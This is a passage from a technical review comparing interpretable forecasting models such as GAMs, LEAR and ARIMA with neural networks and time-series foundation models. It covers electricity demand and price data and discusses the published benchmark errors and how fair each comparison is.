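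One study compared zero-shot foundation models and two simple baselines with networks trained on Alipay data. The table shows mean absolute errors for some of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained network, about 1 million parameters | 0.279 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 0.314 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 0.319 |
| DLinear | Trained linear model | 0.369 |
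| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 0.675 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 0.695 |

Xue and colleagues list DLinear among the deep-learning models, although it is linear. The accuracy gap between CrossFormer and the best interpretable model is 24% if DLinear counts as interpretable, and would be 59% if seasonal naive were used instead. Even 24% may be too high, because the benchmark includes no ARIMA model, GAM or regression with calendar variables.

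Forecastability affected difficulty the most, with average errors 3.64 times as high in the hardest group as in the easiest. Foundation models did best in six of the eight groups, and trained networks did better in the other two, where seasonality was weak. This is consistent with ARIMA's success on seasonal series in the simulation, because Xue and colleagues compared the foundation models mainly with other networks.

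The length of the available history also affected which models were most accurate. Trained networks led when each model received 96 past values, and foundation models led at 576 or more. Most of the series have ten-minute readings, so 96 values cover 16 hours and 576 cover four days. With the short window, a foundation model received less than one daily cycle of these series, whereas a trained network could have learned the cycle from its training data. This probably explains part of the change, and it resembles ARIMA's failure with two yearly cycles, because both models needed data in which the pattern repeated before they could use it.

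A sorted benchmark still compares different series, which may differ in more than the property of interest. CaFE, the evaluation method of Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, changes one property of a real series at a time. It covers eight structures, including trends, overlapping and changing seasonal cycles, sparse events, and the response to a covariate. For each one, the method strengthens a component that the series already has, such as the slope of its trend, and compares the change in the forecast with the change in the true future values:

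$$\text{NRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r(\Delta\hat y_r-\Delta y_r)^2}{\sum_r(\Delta y_r)^2}}$$

If a steeper trend raises the next three true values by 2, 4 and 6, and the forecasts rise by 1, 2 and 3, the score is 0.5. The score would be 0 if the forecasts rose by the full 2, 4 and 6, and 1 if they didn't change.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest forecast error on at least five of the eight structures in each of four test collections. Its competitors were six other foundation models and four very simple baselines, such as a straight trend line, so this ranking is little evidence about ARIMAX or GAMs. On real data selected for a particular structure, choosing a model by its CaFE results gave better forecasts than choosing the overall leader.

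Users of a linear model can work out what the response score measures from the model's equation, while users of a network have to run the experiment. For example, if one degree of cold adds 2 megawatts to demand and the fitted coefficient is 1.5, a change in tomorrow's temperature moves the linear model's forecast by three quarters of the right amount, which gives a score of 0.25.

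## Electricity demand: additive models against networks

National electricity demand suits an additive model unusually well. Forecasters know its main drivers, the calendar and the weather, and most of their effects are smooth, even though individual households switch appliances on and off abruptly. For example, if a million households turn on their electric heaters at different temperatures, spread evenly between 18 and 12 °C, the share of heaters in use rises steadily from none at 18 °C to half at 15 °C and all at 12 °C. A spline can follow that curve with a few coefficients.

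Adding up households also removes much of the noise. Suppose each household's demand at 6 p.m. has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the deviations of any two households have correlation $\rho$. Relative to its mean, the total demand of $N$ households then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho}$$

With $\sigma = \mu$ and $\rho = 0$, this is 100% for one household, 1% for 10,000 and 0.1% for a million. With $\rho = 0.01$, it never falls below 10%, however many households there are. The remaining variation comes from causes that households share, such as cold weather or a public holiday, and most of these are inputs to the model. A lockdown is also a shared cause, but models trained before 2020 had no input for it.

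Fitting a separate additive model for each half-hour accounts for the interaction between temperature and time of day. According to Obst and colleagues, Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, used generalized additive models as its lead forecasting tool in 2020.

### The competition record

GAMs did well in several energy forecasting competitions before foundation models existed. Zimmermann and Ziel recount that GAM-based entries reached the top three of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition in 2012 and took the top two places in 2014. A team using adaptive GAMs, which update the weight on each fitted curve as new data arrive, won a later competition to forecast day-ahead demand after the pandemic had changed people's habits. Adaptation nearly halved the mean absolute error of the team's GAMs. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive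 Probabilistic Electricity Load* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) still uses the winning approach in its study of French national demand.

However, a skilled team can win a competition with a model that would do less well if another team used it. Winning entries also tend to combine several models. One team in the 2012 competition gained 5% by training a machine-learning model on its GAM's errors.

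The team's influence is clear in a challenge that EDF ran for its own staff. *Forecasting Net Load in France*, by Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, describes how 46 teams predicted each day's minimum and maximum net load, which is demand minus renewable generation. The error below is the root mean squared error for the minima plus that for the maxima, averaged over two parts of the test data. The organisers ranked the teams on only one part, so their ranking differs slightly from the order below. LightGBM and XGBoost both combine many boosted trees.

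| Model | Entrant | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Winning team | 2,664 |
| XGBoost | Second-placed team | 3,196 |
| Mostly XGBoost, with a GAM and a recurrent network | Third-placed team | 3,046 |
| GAM | Fifth-placed team | 3,051 |
| Three GAMs, for demand, wind and solar power | Organisers | 4,438 |
| One GAM for net load | Organisers | 7,265 |
| Feed-forward network | Organisers | 14,083 |
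| XGBoost | Organisers | 14,374 |

The organisers' GAM had less than a third of their network's error, but the network may have had a lot of room for improvement. The second-placed team achieved an error of 3,196 with XGBoost, compared with 14,374 for the organisers' own XGBoost model. Modelling demand, wind and solar power separately cut the organisers' GAM error by 39%. The best GAM entry's error was 15% higher than the winner's.

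### Substations and regions

Another competition led to a much fairer comparison between a GAM and a network. The British electricity company Western Power Distribution wanted to know whether it could stop recording demand every minute at a substation. Entrants had to estimate the highest and lowest one-minute demand within each half-hour from the half-hourly averages. This was estimation rather than forecasting, because the models could also use the average for the following half-hour.

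In *High-Resolution Peak Demand Estimation Using Generalized Additive Models and Deep Neural Networks*, the winners, Berrisch, Narajewski and Ziel (2022), gave their GAMs and their deep network the same 21 candidate inputs: three demand values, nine measures of how sharply demand was bending, six weather variables and three calendar variables. They tuned the network with 1,000 trials before each of twelve test months and averaged 50 fitted networks. The table shows the root mean squared error over the twelve months.

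| Model | Error (MW) |
|---|---|
| GAM with three curves | 0.1423 |
| GAM with 21 curves and 57 pairwise surfaces | 0.1155 |
| GAM with 21 curves and all 210 pairwise surfaces | 0.1150 |
| Deep network | 0.1174 |
| Average of the two larger GAMs and the network | 0.1137 |

The largest GAM was 2% more accurate than the network, but the GAM with three curves was 17% less accurate. Few people would read the largest GAM's 210 surfaces. Removing 153 of them barely reduced its accuracy, but the remaining 57 are still a lot to inspect. A reader who wants a model that fits on one page therefore loses accuracy here, partly because the simplest GAM uses fewer inputs. Averaging the GAMs with the network reduced the error by another 1%, and a slightly modified combination won the competition.

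Networks might have a clearer advantage when the forecast covers many places. A *graph network* treats regions or substations as linked nodes and lets the forecast for one node draw on data from its neighbours. A GAM for one region normally uses only that region's inputs. In *Plugging Attention into Power Grids*, Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues (2025) argue that GAMs often miss these spatial links, but they did not test a GAM. Their stated reason is that their data had few informative covariates, especially the British data, which contained only calendar variables and past demand. That is less convincing for their French data, which included regional temperature, wind and sunshine as well as a detailed calendar.

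Their study therefore compares graph networks with a feed-forward network, a seasonal ARIMA model without covariates, and forecasts that repeat an earlier day. For total French demand in 2019, the best type of graph network had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.11% when they averaged ten training runs. The feed-forward network's error was 1.41% in its best run, and seasonal ARIMA's was 3.29%. Obst and colleagues' GAM had an error of 1.39% on French demand between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, and an adaptive version had 1.26%. The periods and inputs differ, so these figures only suggest that GAMs and networks have errors in the same range.

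The British data came from household smart meters, grouped by substation. The best graph network had an error of 6.54%, compared with 8.06% for seasonal ARIMA. But seasonal ARIMA beat six of the eight types of graph network, even after averaging over training runs. All the models were trained on only ten days of data and tested on three, so these results are weak evidence of how they would rank with a normal amount of history.

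### Hourly demand in 24 countries

The broadest direct comparison of a GAM and a network covers 24 European countries. Zimmermann and Ziel trained both models on four years of hourly demand and forecast the next 52 weeks, from each of 100 randomly chosen starting dates. Both models received the hour of the day, week and year, the holidays, and two smoothed temperature series. Weather forecasts don't extend a year ahead, so the future temperatures were little more than seasonal averages. The GAM also had terms for the slowly changing level and yearly pattern of demand, a correction for recent errors, and a weekday adjustment for fixed-date holidays. The table gives mean absolute errors in gigawatts.

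| Model | France | Germany | Sum over 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GAM | 3.761 | 2.324 | 16.768 |
| GAM without the slowly changing terms | 3.527 | 2.404 | 16.071 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 3.744 | 2.766 | 17.582 |
| Same hour one year earlier | 4.536 | 3.339 | 20.519 |
| Linear regression with temperature | 5.603 | 7.684 | 37.893 |

The accuracy gap between the full GAM and the network is 0.5% in France and −19% in Germany. The full GAM was more accurate in 15 countries and the network in eight, with a tie in Sweden. Without the slowly changing terms, the GAM was more accurate than the network in all 24 countries. This version's inputs are also closer to the network's, but choosing it after seeing the results biases the comparison somewhat in the GAM's favor.

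The slowly changing terms made the forecasts worse because of the pandemic. When a forecast started in spring 2020, the full GAM projected the low lockdown demand over the whole year, but actual demand soon recovered. When Zimmermann and Ziel gave the model the lockdown dates, which no forecaster could have known in advance, its error fell to 3.601 gigawatts in France and 2.292 in Germany.

The comparison used a weak network, with only about half as many hidden units as inputs. A network with 20 inputs, for example, would have 11 hidden units and roughly 240 weights, while the GAM's calendar terms alone have 384 coefficients before smoothing. The GAM, though easier to interpret, was therefore arguably the more flexible model. The network also received the hour as a plain number from 0 to 23, so it had to learn that 11 p.m. and midnight are adjacent. The GAM's cyclic curves build this in,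 which may explain why the network did especially badly in the early hours of the night. A larger network with better inputs might have closed the gap in Germany.

With the linear regression as the only interpretable model, the accuracy gap would have been 54% in the network's favour.

Some inputs mattered as much as the choice between a GAM and a network. Removing temperature raised the GAM's error by 18% in France, where many homes have electric heating, and by 5% in Germany. Removing holidays raised it by 1% in France and 16% in Germany.

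### The French lockdown

A sudden change in behaviour is a harder test for day-ahead forecasts, because the forecaster has to respond within days. Obst and colleagues trained their models on French demand from 2012 to August 2019 and tested them before and during the first lockdown. The GAM's inputs were the calendar, several measures of temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They used observed temperatures, so the errors are lower than they would have been with weather forecasts. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors.

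| Model | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with ARIMA errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Adaptive GAM, constant weights assumed | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Adaptive GAM, drifting weights | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive GAM, drifting weights and a jump at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
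| Combination of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Before the lockdown, choosing the GAM over ARIMA reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points, while adaptation reduced it by only 0.1. In the first month of lockdown, adaptation mattered more than the choice between these two interpretable models. It reduced the error by 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for choosing the GAM.

Obst and colleagues did not test a network, so their experiment cannot show whether adaptation matters more than the choice between a GAM and a network. Developers can also update networks with recent data, and Obst and colleagues planned to try their methods on them. A fair test would need fixed and adaptive versions of both models. Comparing an adaptive GAM with a fixed network would make a gain from updating look like an advantage of the GAM's form.

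Much of the gain from adaptation also depended on human knowledge. The filter barely improved on the fixed GAM when the weights were assumed constant, but allowing one large jump at the start of the lockdown cut its error from 4.81% to 2.79%. The researchers chose the date of the jump because they knew about the lockdown, whereas the version with drifting weights alone adapted using only the data.

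Adaptation needs data from the new conditions, which are scarce at first. On 16 and 17 March, the fixed GAM's root mean squared error was 3,005 megawatts, and the best adaptive version's was 2,674. Obst and colleagues reduced the error to 1,984 megawatts by using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian GAM had changed and applied the same changes, scaled for size, to the French model. Because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, this version's error from mid-April was 6.09%, almost twice that of the fixed GAM.

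Plots of daily demand showed that every day of the lockdown resembled a Saturday, so another GAM was run with its day-of-the-week input always set to Saturday. Its error in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the fixed GAM's. But it predicted too little demand while the other models predicted too much, so adding it to the combination lowered the error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The same change would work for a network with the day of the week as an input.

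Readability did help the researchers understand what had changed. In a version that refitted all the coefficients, those on the previous day's demand changed most. The Monday coefficient fell sharply and the Saturday one rose. The old coefficients reflected a rise in demand from Sunday to Monday and a drop from Friday to Saturday, and both changes had become smaller.

Adaptation is also useful outside emergencies. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) found that it substantially improved forecasts of regional net load in Great Britain and of demand in seven American cities. Removing two hard-to-obtain covariates also worsened the adaptive model's forecasts less than the fixed model's, so weights that change over time can make up for some missing inputs.

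### Foundation models on demand data

Foundation models are a stronger challenge to GAMs than the small networks of the earlier studies. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), the largest of three tests from that year, compared foundation models with tree-based models on 54 energy series. These include national, industrial and household demand, prices, wind power and electric car charging. The forecasts covered the next 96 to 288 time steps, or one to three days for most series.

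Obermeier and colleagues gave covariates to both groups of models. For most series, these were calendar variables and weather forecasts available when the forecast was made, so no model could benefit from knowing the actual weather. They measured error as the root mean squared error divided by the series' average absolute value. Chronos-2 with covariates had a median error of 0.472, compared with 0.474 for TiRex-2, 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forest. Chronos-2's error was 23% lower than XGBoost's, although XGBoost was trained on each series' full history and Chronos-2 received at most 8,000 recent values.

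Some features of the design put the trees at a disadvantage. Obermeier and colleagues tuned them on at most 5,000 time steps, or 52 days of 15-minute data, and did not retrain them during the test. The standard XGBoost model also built each forecast on its own earlier forecasts, so errors could accumulate over as many as 288 steps. A multi-output version ranked only slightly better, which suggests error accumulation was not the main problem.

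XGBoost is not inherently interpretable, so the 23% is not an accuracy gap in the sense used here. Still, the best GAM and XGBoost entries in EDF's challenge had similar errors, so a model that clearly beats XGBoost on national demand might also beat a GAM. But the 23% covers all kinds of energy data, many much noisier than national demand.

It was also unclear whether covariates helped. Chronos-2 ranked best with covariates, but its lead over the version without them was not statistically significant across the 54 series. Cheong, Jiang and Ng (2026), in *Assessing Electricity Demand Forecasting with Exogenous Data in Time Series Foundation Models*, examined the same question for demand in Singapore and the Australian Capital Territory. They ran each model with about 30 weather, air-quality and calendar variables, with a smaller selection, and with past demand only. They trained the LSTM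 on each region's data. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors for hourly forecasts with a 24-hour horizon.

| Model | Singapore, demand only | Singapore, all covariates | Australia, demand only | Australia, all covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 1.29% | 1.30% | 4.07% | 4.01% |
| LSTM | 1.04% | 1.36% | 6.71% | 5.93% |

Adding the full set of covariates had little effect on Chronos-2, changing its error by between a 4% increase and a 3% reduction across all hourly horizons. The LSTM's error fell by 12% in Australia but rose by 31% in Singapore. Singapore's climate varies little, so the 30 extra inputs probably added more estimation error than information. With only seven to ten selected covariates, the LSTM's error there was 1.15%.

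Hertel and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the actual weather for the day being forecast, which may explain why their 27% reduction on German regional demand seems to conflict with these results. Cheong and colleagues' input windows covered the past 512 hours, and past weather adds little when past demand already reflects it. Chronos-2 may use temperature well when it receives the forecast day's value and gain little otherwise. Neither study separates temperature from the calendar variables, so the size of the temperature effect remains unclear.

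Simeone (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, tested day-ahead forecasts for the Texas grid and included two interpretable models, Prophet and seasonal ARIMA. The table shows mean absolute scaled error (MASE), measured relative to a forecast that repeats the load from the same hour one week earlier.

| Model | 24 hours of history | 2,048 hours of history |
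|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2 | 1.304 | 0.307 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.549 | 0.315 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.659 | 0.334 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 15.1 | 0.37 |
| Prophet | over 74 | 0.61 |

With a single day of history, the readable models failed completely, so pretraining is an advantage for a new substation, but grid operators have years of national data. With 2,048 hours of history, about twelve weeks, the accuracy gap between the best network and seasonal ARIMA is 17%. The gap would be 50% if Prophet were the only readable model compared.

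Both figures probably overstate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. Simeone gave no model any temperature data, although air conditioning drives the summer peak in Texas. Twelve weeks of data are too few to learn a yearly pattern, and the ARIMA model included a daily seasonal pattern but no weekly one. An operator would normally fit a GAM to several years of demand data, with temperature, holidays and lagged demand as inputs.

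None of these three tests includes such a GAM. Prophet is additive, but without temperature or lagged demand it lacks the terms that make GAMs accurate for this task. The comparison would be easy to run on French national demand, because it is among the FETS series and forecasters have already specified and tested adaptive GAMs for it. The test period would have to come after the networks' pretraining, since most foundation models have electricity demand in their training data, as Cheong and colleagues note.

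A fair comparison would also give both kinds of model the same weather forecasts. In their 2026 study of French demand, de Vilmarest and colleagues ran an adaptive GAM with three different weather forecasts and averaged the results. For 2024, the average had a root mean squared error of 957 megawatts, compared with 1,000 for the best single weather forecast. This 4% reduction is larger than the difference between the full GAM and the network in France, or between the largest GAM and the network at the British substation.

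## Electricity prices: linear models against networks

Electricity prices are harder for a linear model to forecast than national demand. One more gigawatt of demand barely moves the price when power is plentiful, because the next plant brought into use is only slightly more expensive, but it can double the price when nearly every plant is running. LEAR, the linear autoregression whose inputs the LASSO selects, can represent this difference only through its price transformation, whereas a network can learn it directly.

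Day-ahead prices also make a fair test. Traders typically have forecasts of the next day's demand, wind and solar generation when they bid, so every model can use the same covariates. A new auction each day gives 730 separate forecasts in two years. The field also has agreed benchmarks. Lago and colleagues published five datasets with ready-made versions of LEAR and a feed-forward network because earlier comparisons had settled little. Those studies usually tested a new network against simple statistical models, or an advanced statistical model against simple machine learning, and found their own method better.

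### The original benchmark results

The comparison by Lago and colleagues predates foundation models and uses test years between 2015 and 2018. They averaged the forecasts of four LEAR fits with different training windows and, separately, those of four networks with two hidden layers and different settings. Both kinds of model could use the same past prices, covariate forecasts and day of the week, and both were updated daily with new data. The relative mean absolute error (rMAE) below is a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the price from the same hour a week earlier.

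| Market | LEAR, rMAE | Networks, rMAE | Gap | LEAR, root mean squared error | Networks, root mean squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 0.420 | 0.403 | 4% | 3.36 | 3.33 | 1% |
| PJM (United States) | 0.476 | 0.439 | 8% | 5.13 | 4.64 | 10% |
| Belgium | 0.604 | 0.573 | 5% | 15.97 | 16.13 | −1% |
| France | 0.543 | 0.533 | 2% | 10.68 | 11.74 | −10% |
| Germany | 0.395 | 0.377 | 5% | 6.51 | 6.00 | 8% |

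The networks had the lower absolute error in all five markets, and all of these differences were significant under a test related to the Diebold–Mariano test. In Belgium and France, however, LEAR had the lower squared error.

Both results can be true because the networks are trained to minimise absolute errors and LEAR to minimise squared errors. As with intermittent demand, forecasting the median minimises absolute errors, while forecasting the mean minimises squared errors. Suppose a price is 50 euros nine times out of ten and 250 euros otherwise, so its median is 50 and its mean is 70. Always forecasting 50 gives a lower mean absolute error than always forecasting 70 (20 against 36) but a higher root mean squared error (63 against 60).

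LEAR's price transformation weakens this effect, because the mean of the transformed prices, once converted back to euros, usually lies closer to the median. A few extreme hours may matter more, since price spikes were very common in Belgium and France. Over the 17,472 French test hours, a single error of about 645 euros would be enough to account for the whole gap in total squared error between the networks and LEAR. LEAR's 10% lead in France is therefore weak evidence about ordinary hours. Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors because the cost of buying electricity rises in proportion to its price.

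Averaging helped LEAR more than it helped the networks in four of the five markets. In the Nordic market, the best single network's rMAE was 12% lower than the best single LEAR fit's, but the gap shrank to 4% when both were averaged. In France, the LEAR average beat the best single network. If Lago and colleagues had compared the averaged networks with a single LEAR fit, the Nordic gap would have been 15%, most of it due to averaging.

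### Adding a network to a linear model

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, add a small network to a linear equation for each hour $h$ of day $d$:

$$\hat p_{d,h} = \beta_{h,0} + \sum_{i=1}^{15}\beta_{h,i}\,x_{i} + \mathrm{NN}_h(\mathbf{x})$$

In the German version, the 15 linear inputs are four past prices, the forecasts of solar, onshore wind, offshore wind and demand, four fuel and carbon prices, and indicators for Monday, Saturday and Sunday. The network has one hidden layer. In principle, the linear equation captures the main effects and the network models only the nonlinear remainder.

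Even so, the coefficients $\beta$ cannot be interpreted as the effects of the inputs. The hidden units use the function $\sigma(z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Two such units can form $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = 1.01z$, which is linear, so the network can represent any part of a linear effect. If a price one euro higher yesterday raises the forecast by 0.8 euros, the coefficient could be 0.8, 0.3 or −2, with the network supplying the rest. El Mahtout and Ziel mention a method that would remove this ambiguity but did not use it because they prioritized accuracy.

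They tested the model on prices for Germany (with Luxembourg) and Spain from January 2023 to January 2025. The benchmarks were LEAR, a network with two hidden layers, and a GAM that updates its stored calculations as new data arrive. The table shows mean absolute errors in euros per megawatt-hour. The version with 175 inputs uses the past prices and covariate forecasts for all 24 hours to predict each hour's price.

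| Model | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 16.16 | 13.24 |
| GAM | 15.34 | 13.13 |
| Benchmark network | 13.95 | 12.54 |
| Linear, 15 inputs | 13.86 | 11.97 |
| Linear, 175 inputs | 13.68 | 12.16 |
| Linear plus network, 15 linear inputs | 12.39 | 11.69 |
| Linear plus network, 175 linear inputs | 12.33 | 11.63 |
| Ten linear models combined, 15 inputs | 12.65 | 11.32 |
| Ten linear-plus-network models combined, 15 linear inputs | 11.66 | 10.79 |

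The gain over LEAR has several sources, and the table allows a rough separation:

- *Nonlinearity.* Adding the network to the 15-input linear model cut the error by 11% in Germany and 2% in Spain. For the combined models, the reductions were 8% and 5%.
- *Extra inputs.* Going from 15 to 175 inputs changed the linear model's error by less than 2% in either direction.
- *Forecast combination.* The combination gives more weight to models that have recently done well at the hour in question. It cut the linear model's error by 9% in Germany and 5% in Spain, and the linear-plus-network model's by 6% and 8%.
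- *Re-estimation.* El Mahtout and Ziel start each day's training from the previous day's weights. In Germany, this gave an error 3% lower than training from scratch every day, and it was seven times as fast. Since all the models in the table learn from new data daily, the 3% is the benefit of this way of updating, not of updating as such.

The largest single difference in Germany is between two linear models. The simple 15-input equation had an error 14% lower than LEAR's in Germany and 10% lower in Spain. The study does not isolate the reasons, but several differences may have contributed. LEAR minimised squared errors, while the new models minimised absolute errors. LEAR also used a fixed training window of two years, which at first consisted mostly of prices from the energy crisis, whereas the new models used an amount of recent data chosen by tuning. LEAR received wind and solar generation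 as one total instead of separate inputs. Finally, LEAR was a single fit, without the averaging over four windows that had helped it so much in the earlier benchmark.

The accuracy gap between the combined linear-plus-network models and LEAR is 28% in Germany and 19% in Spain. The gap between them and the combined linear models is 8% and 5%. Choosing the best version of each kind changes these figures by less than one percentage point. The smaller figures are better estimates of the accuracy lost to interpretability here, because the models compared have the same inputs, training method and combination. The combined linear models are also easier to read than LEAR. They do not transform the price nonlinearly, so a weighted average of ten equations is also a linear equation, with at most 15 coefficients for each hour, although the weights change from day to day.

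The GAM's forecast error was about 10% higher than the small linear model's in both markets, although the two models had the same 15 inputs. A spline can reproduce any straight line, so the GAM's approximation error cannot be the larger one. The cause must be the fitting, perhaps the choice of training window or the use of least squares. The GAM also had no pairwise term for wind and demand, the interaction most likely to matter when capacity is short. For both reasons, this is a weak test of how well an additive model could forecast prices.

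A second test covers the energy crisis in Germany. Because less history was available, the training windows for LEAR and the network shrank to one year. The figures are again mean absolute errors.

| Period | LEAR | GAM | Benchmark network | Linear plus network, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2021 | 7.88 | 7.21 | 6.56 | 5.94 |
| September 2021 to mid-January 2023 | 32.54 | 33.11 | 29.76 | 24.31 |
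| Mid-January 2023 to mid-January 2024 | 17.01 | 16.34 | 17.73 | 11.51 |

The benchmark network beat the better interpretable model by 9% before and during the crisis, but trailed it by 9% afterwards. Someone who had picked the network in 2021 for its better record would have had the least accurate of the four models in 2023. The network's settings dated from before the test began, which may explain the reversal. The linear-plus-network combination kept its lead throughout, but El Mahtout and Ziel do not report results for their linear models in these periods, so it is unknown how much of the lead came from nonlinearity.

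Their additional test on the PJM market shows that the comparison depends heavily on the strength of the benchmark. The combined model had a mean absolute error of 2.90, compared with 3.08 for the benchmark network. But the four averaged networks from the older study by Lago and colleagues had a lower error, 2.78, on the same test days. The new benchmark was a single network, and its automatic search for good settings ran for 500 trials instead of 1,500.

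### Nine foundation-model variants

Lipiecki and Weron ran a longer test on five years of prices from Germany, Poland and Spain (2021 to 2025). They compared nine variants of foundation models, all zero-shot, with two models built for this market. These were LEAR, again averaged over four training windows, and the distributional network, a multilayer perceptron that predicts a probability distribution for each hour's price. The table gives mean absolute errors in euros per megawatt-hour for both market-specific models and five of the foundation-model variants.

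| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
| Distributional network | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| TabPFN-2 | 12.62 | 13.47 | 11.01 |
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 16.82 | 13.88 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |
| Gap, LEAR to best network | 21% | 11% | 17% |

This is stronger evidence of an accuracy gap than any result on electricity demand. The test period is long and includes a crisis, and the TabPFN models' advantage over both benchmarks was significant at the 1% level in every market. The advantage also holds for root mean squared error, with gaps of 15%, 10% and 12%, so it does not depend on whether the score favours means or medians. TabPFN was pretrained only on artificial data, so the test prices cannot have been in its pretraining data. LEAR had the same lagged prices,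 demand and renewable forecasts, fuel prices and weekday as TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3, so the most likely explanation is that the TabPFN models make better use of the same information.

Foundation models in general do not share this advantage. Moirai-2, which received only past prices, had an error 37% higher than LEAR's in Germany. TimesFM-2.5, which takes covariates through a separate linear regression, did worse than LEAR in all three markets. Chronos-2 uses covariates directly and was within 3% of LEAR in all three. Lipiecki and Weron also cite a study of five European markets in 2024 in which none of six foundation models, used without covariates, significantly beat a simple decomposition into seasonal patterns. The distributional network beat LEAR by 8% in Germany and 5% in Spain but did slightly worse in Poland.

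LEAR was the only interpretable model in this study. In El Mahtout and Ziel's German data, a combination of ten linear models had an error 22% lower than LEAR's, about the same as TabPFN's 21% advantage here. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the periods differ and Lipiecki and Weron used a stronger version of LEAR. Still, a better linear model or a carefully specified GAM might reduce TabPFN's advantage.

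*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) shows, using American prices, that a better linear model can close most of such a gap. It tests forecasts for 2025, chosen because that year falls after the known pretraining data of most of its foundation models. The better linear model, CING-LEAR, is a variant of LEAR that uses a group LASSO, which keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients together.

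| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| LEAR | 5.02 |
| Benchmark network | 4.94 |
| Chronos-2 without covariates | 4.70 |
| Automatic ARIMA with covariates | 4.64 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | 4.52 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.11 |
| Average of CING-LEAR and Chronos-2 | 3.92 |

Automatic ARIMA with covariates, a form of ARIMAX, beat LEAR as well as the benchmark network and the six other networks that Pan and Ezzat trained for the task. The gap to Chronos-2 is 18% for LEAR but 2% for CING-LEAR. Ezzat helped develop CING-LEAR, so it may have been tuned more carefully than its rivals.

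Neither the linear model, CING-LEAR, nor the network, Chronos-2, was clearly better during price spikes, which Pan and Ezzat defined as the lowest and highest 5% of prices. In those hours, CING-LEAR's mean absolute error was 1% lower than that of Chronos-2, but its root mean squared error was 3% higher. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave an error 4% lower than that of Chronos-2 alone, so the models must make partly different mistakes. A company that already uses a foundation model could therefore still gain from running a linear one beside it.

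### What a better forecast earns

A 21% lower error does not mean 21% more money. Lipiecki and Weron measured the economic value of each forecast by simulating a battery that stores one megawatt-hour and can buy and sell once a day. Charging and discharging each lose 5% of the energy, and each round trip costs 25 euros. If the trader expects to buy at a price $\hat p_b$ and sell later at $\hat p_s$, the expected profit is

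$$\hat\pi = 0.95\,\hat p_s - \frac{\hat p_b}{0.95} - 25$$

With prices of 20 and 100 euros, this is 95 − 21 − 25 = 49 euros. The trader picks the two hours with the highest expected profit and trades only if that profit is positive. The simplest strategy places orders without price limits. The other strategies set a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast quantiles, and the exchange executes both orders or neither. Under the strictest one, the trader buys only below the forecast's 75% quantile and sells only above its 25% quantile. The table shows total profits over the five years, in euros.

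| Strategy and forecast | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, LEAR | 128,843 | 102,967 | 62,661 |
| No limits, best network | 132,716 | 106,685 | 64,595 |
| Perfect foresight | 143,474 | 123,439 | 77,558 |
| Strictest limits, LEAR | 74,324 | 56,621 | 38,098 |
| Strictest limits, best network | 86,123 | 73,731 | 46,714 |

Without price limits, the best network earned only 3% to 4% more than LEAR. In Germany, this is about 775 euros a year for each megawatt-hour of storage. The battery's operator needs to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive, and a forecast that is 20 euros too high all day still shows this. The difference is larger as a share of the profit that LEAR missed. In Germany, perfect foresight would have earned 14,631 euros more than LEAR, and the best network earned 26% of that extra profit. The share was 18% in Poland and 13% in Spain.

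Under the strictest limits, the strategy earned more with the distributional network, the best of the networks, than with LEAR: 16% more in Germany, 30% more in Poland and 23% more in Spain. In Poland, the network's average error was slightly higher than LEAR's. The strategy depends on quantiles, but LEAR predicts only a single price, so Lipiecki and Weron had to build its quantiles from the previous year's forecast errors. The distributional network learns how uncertainty changes with conditions.

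However, these larger differences do not reliably measure forecast quality. Every model in this test earned at least as much when its limits were looser. A model that overstates its uncertainty sets looser limits, trades more often and may earn more than one whose quantiles are correct. Lipiecki and Weron acknowledge that the better forecast does not always earn more under these strategies. A trader using LEAR could also drop the limits and earn more in total than any model did under the strictest ones, but would take some larger losses.

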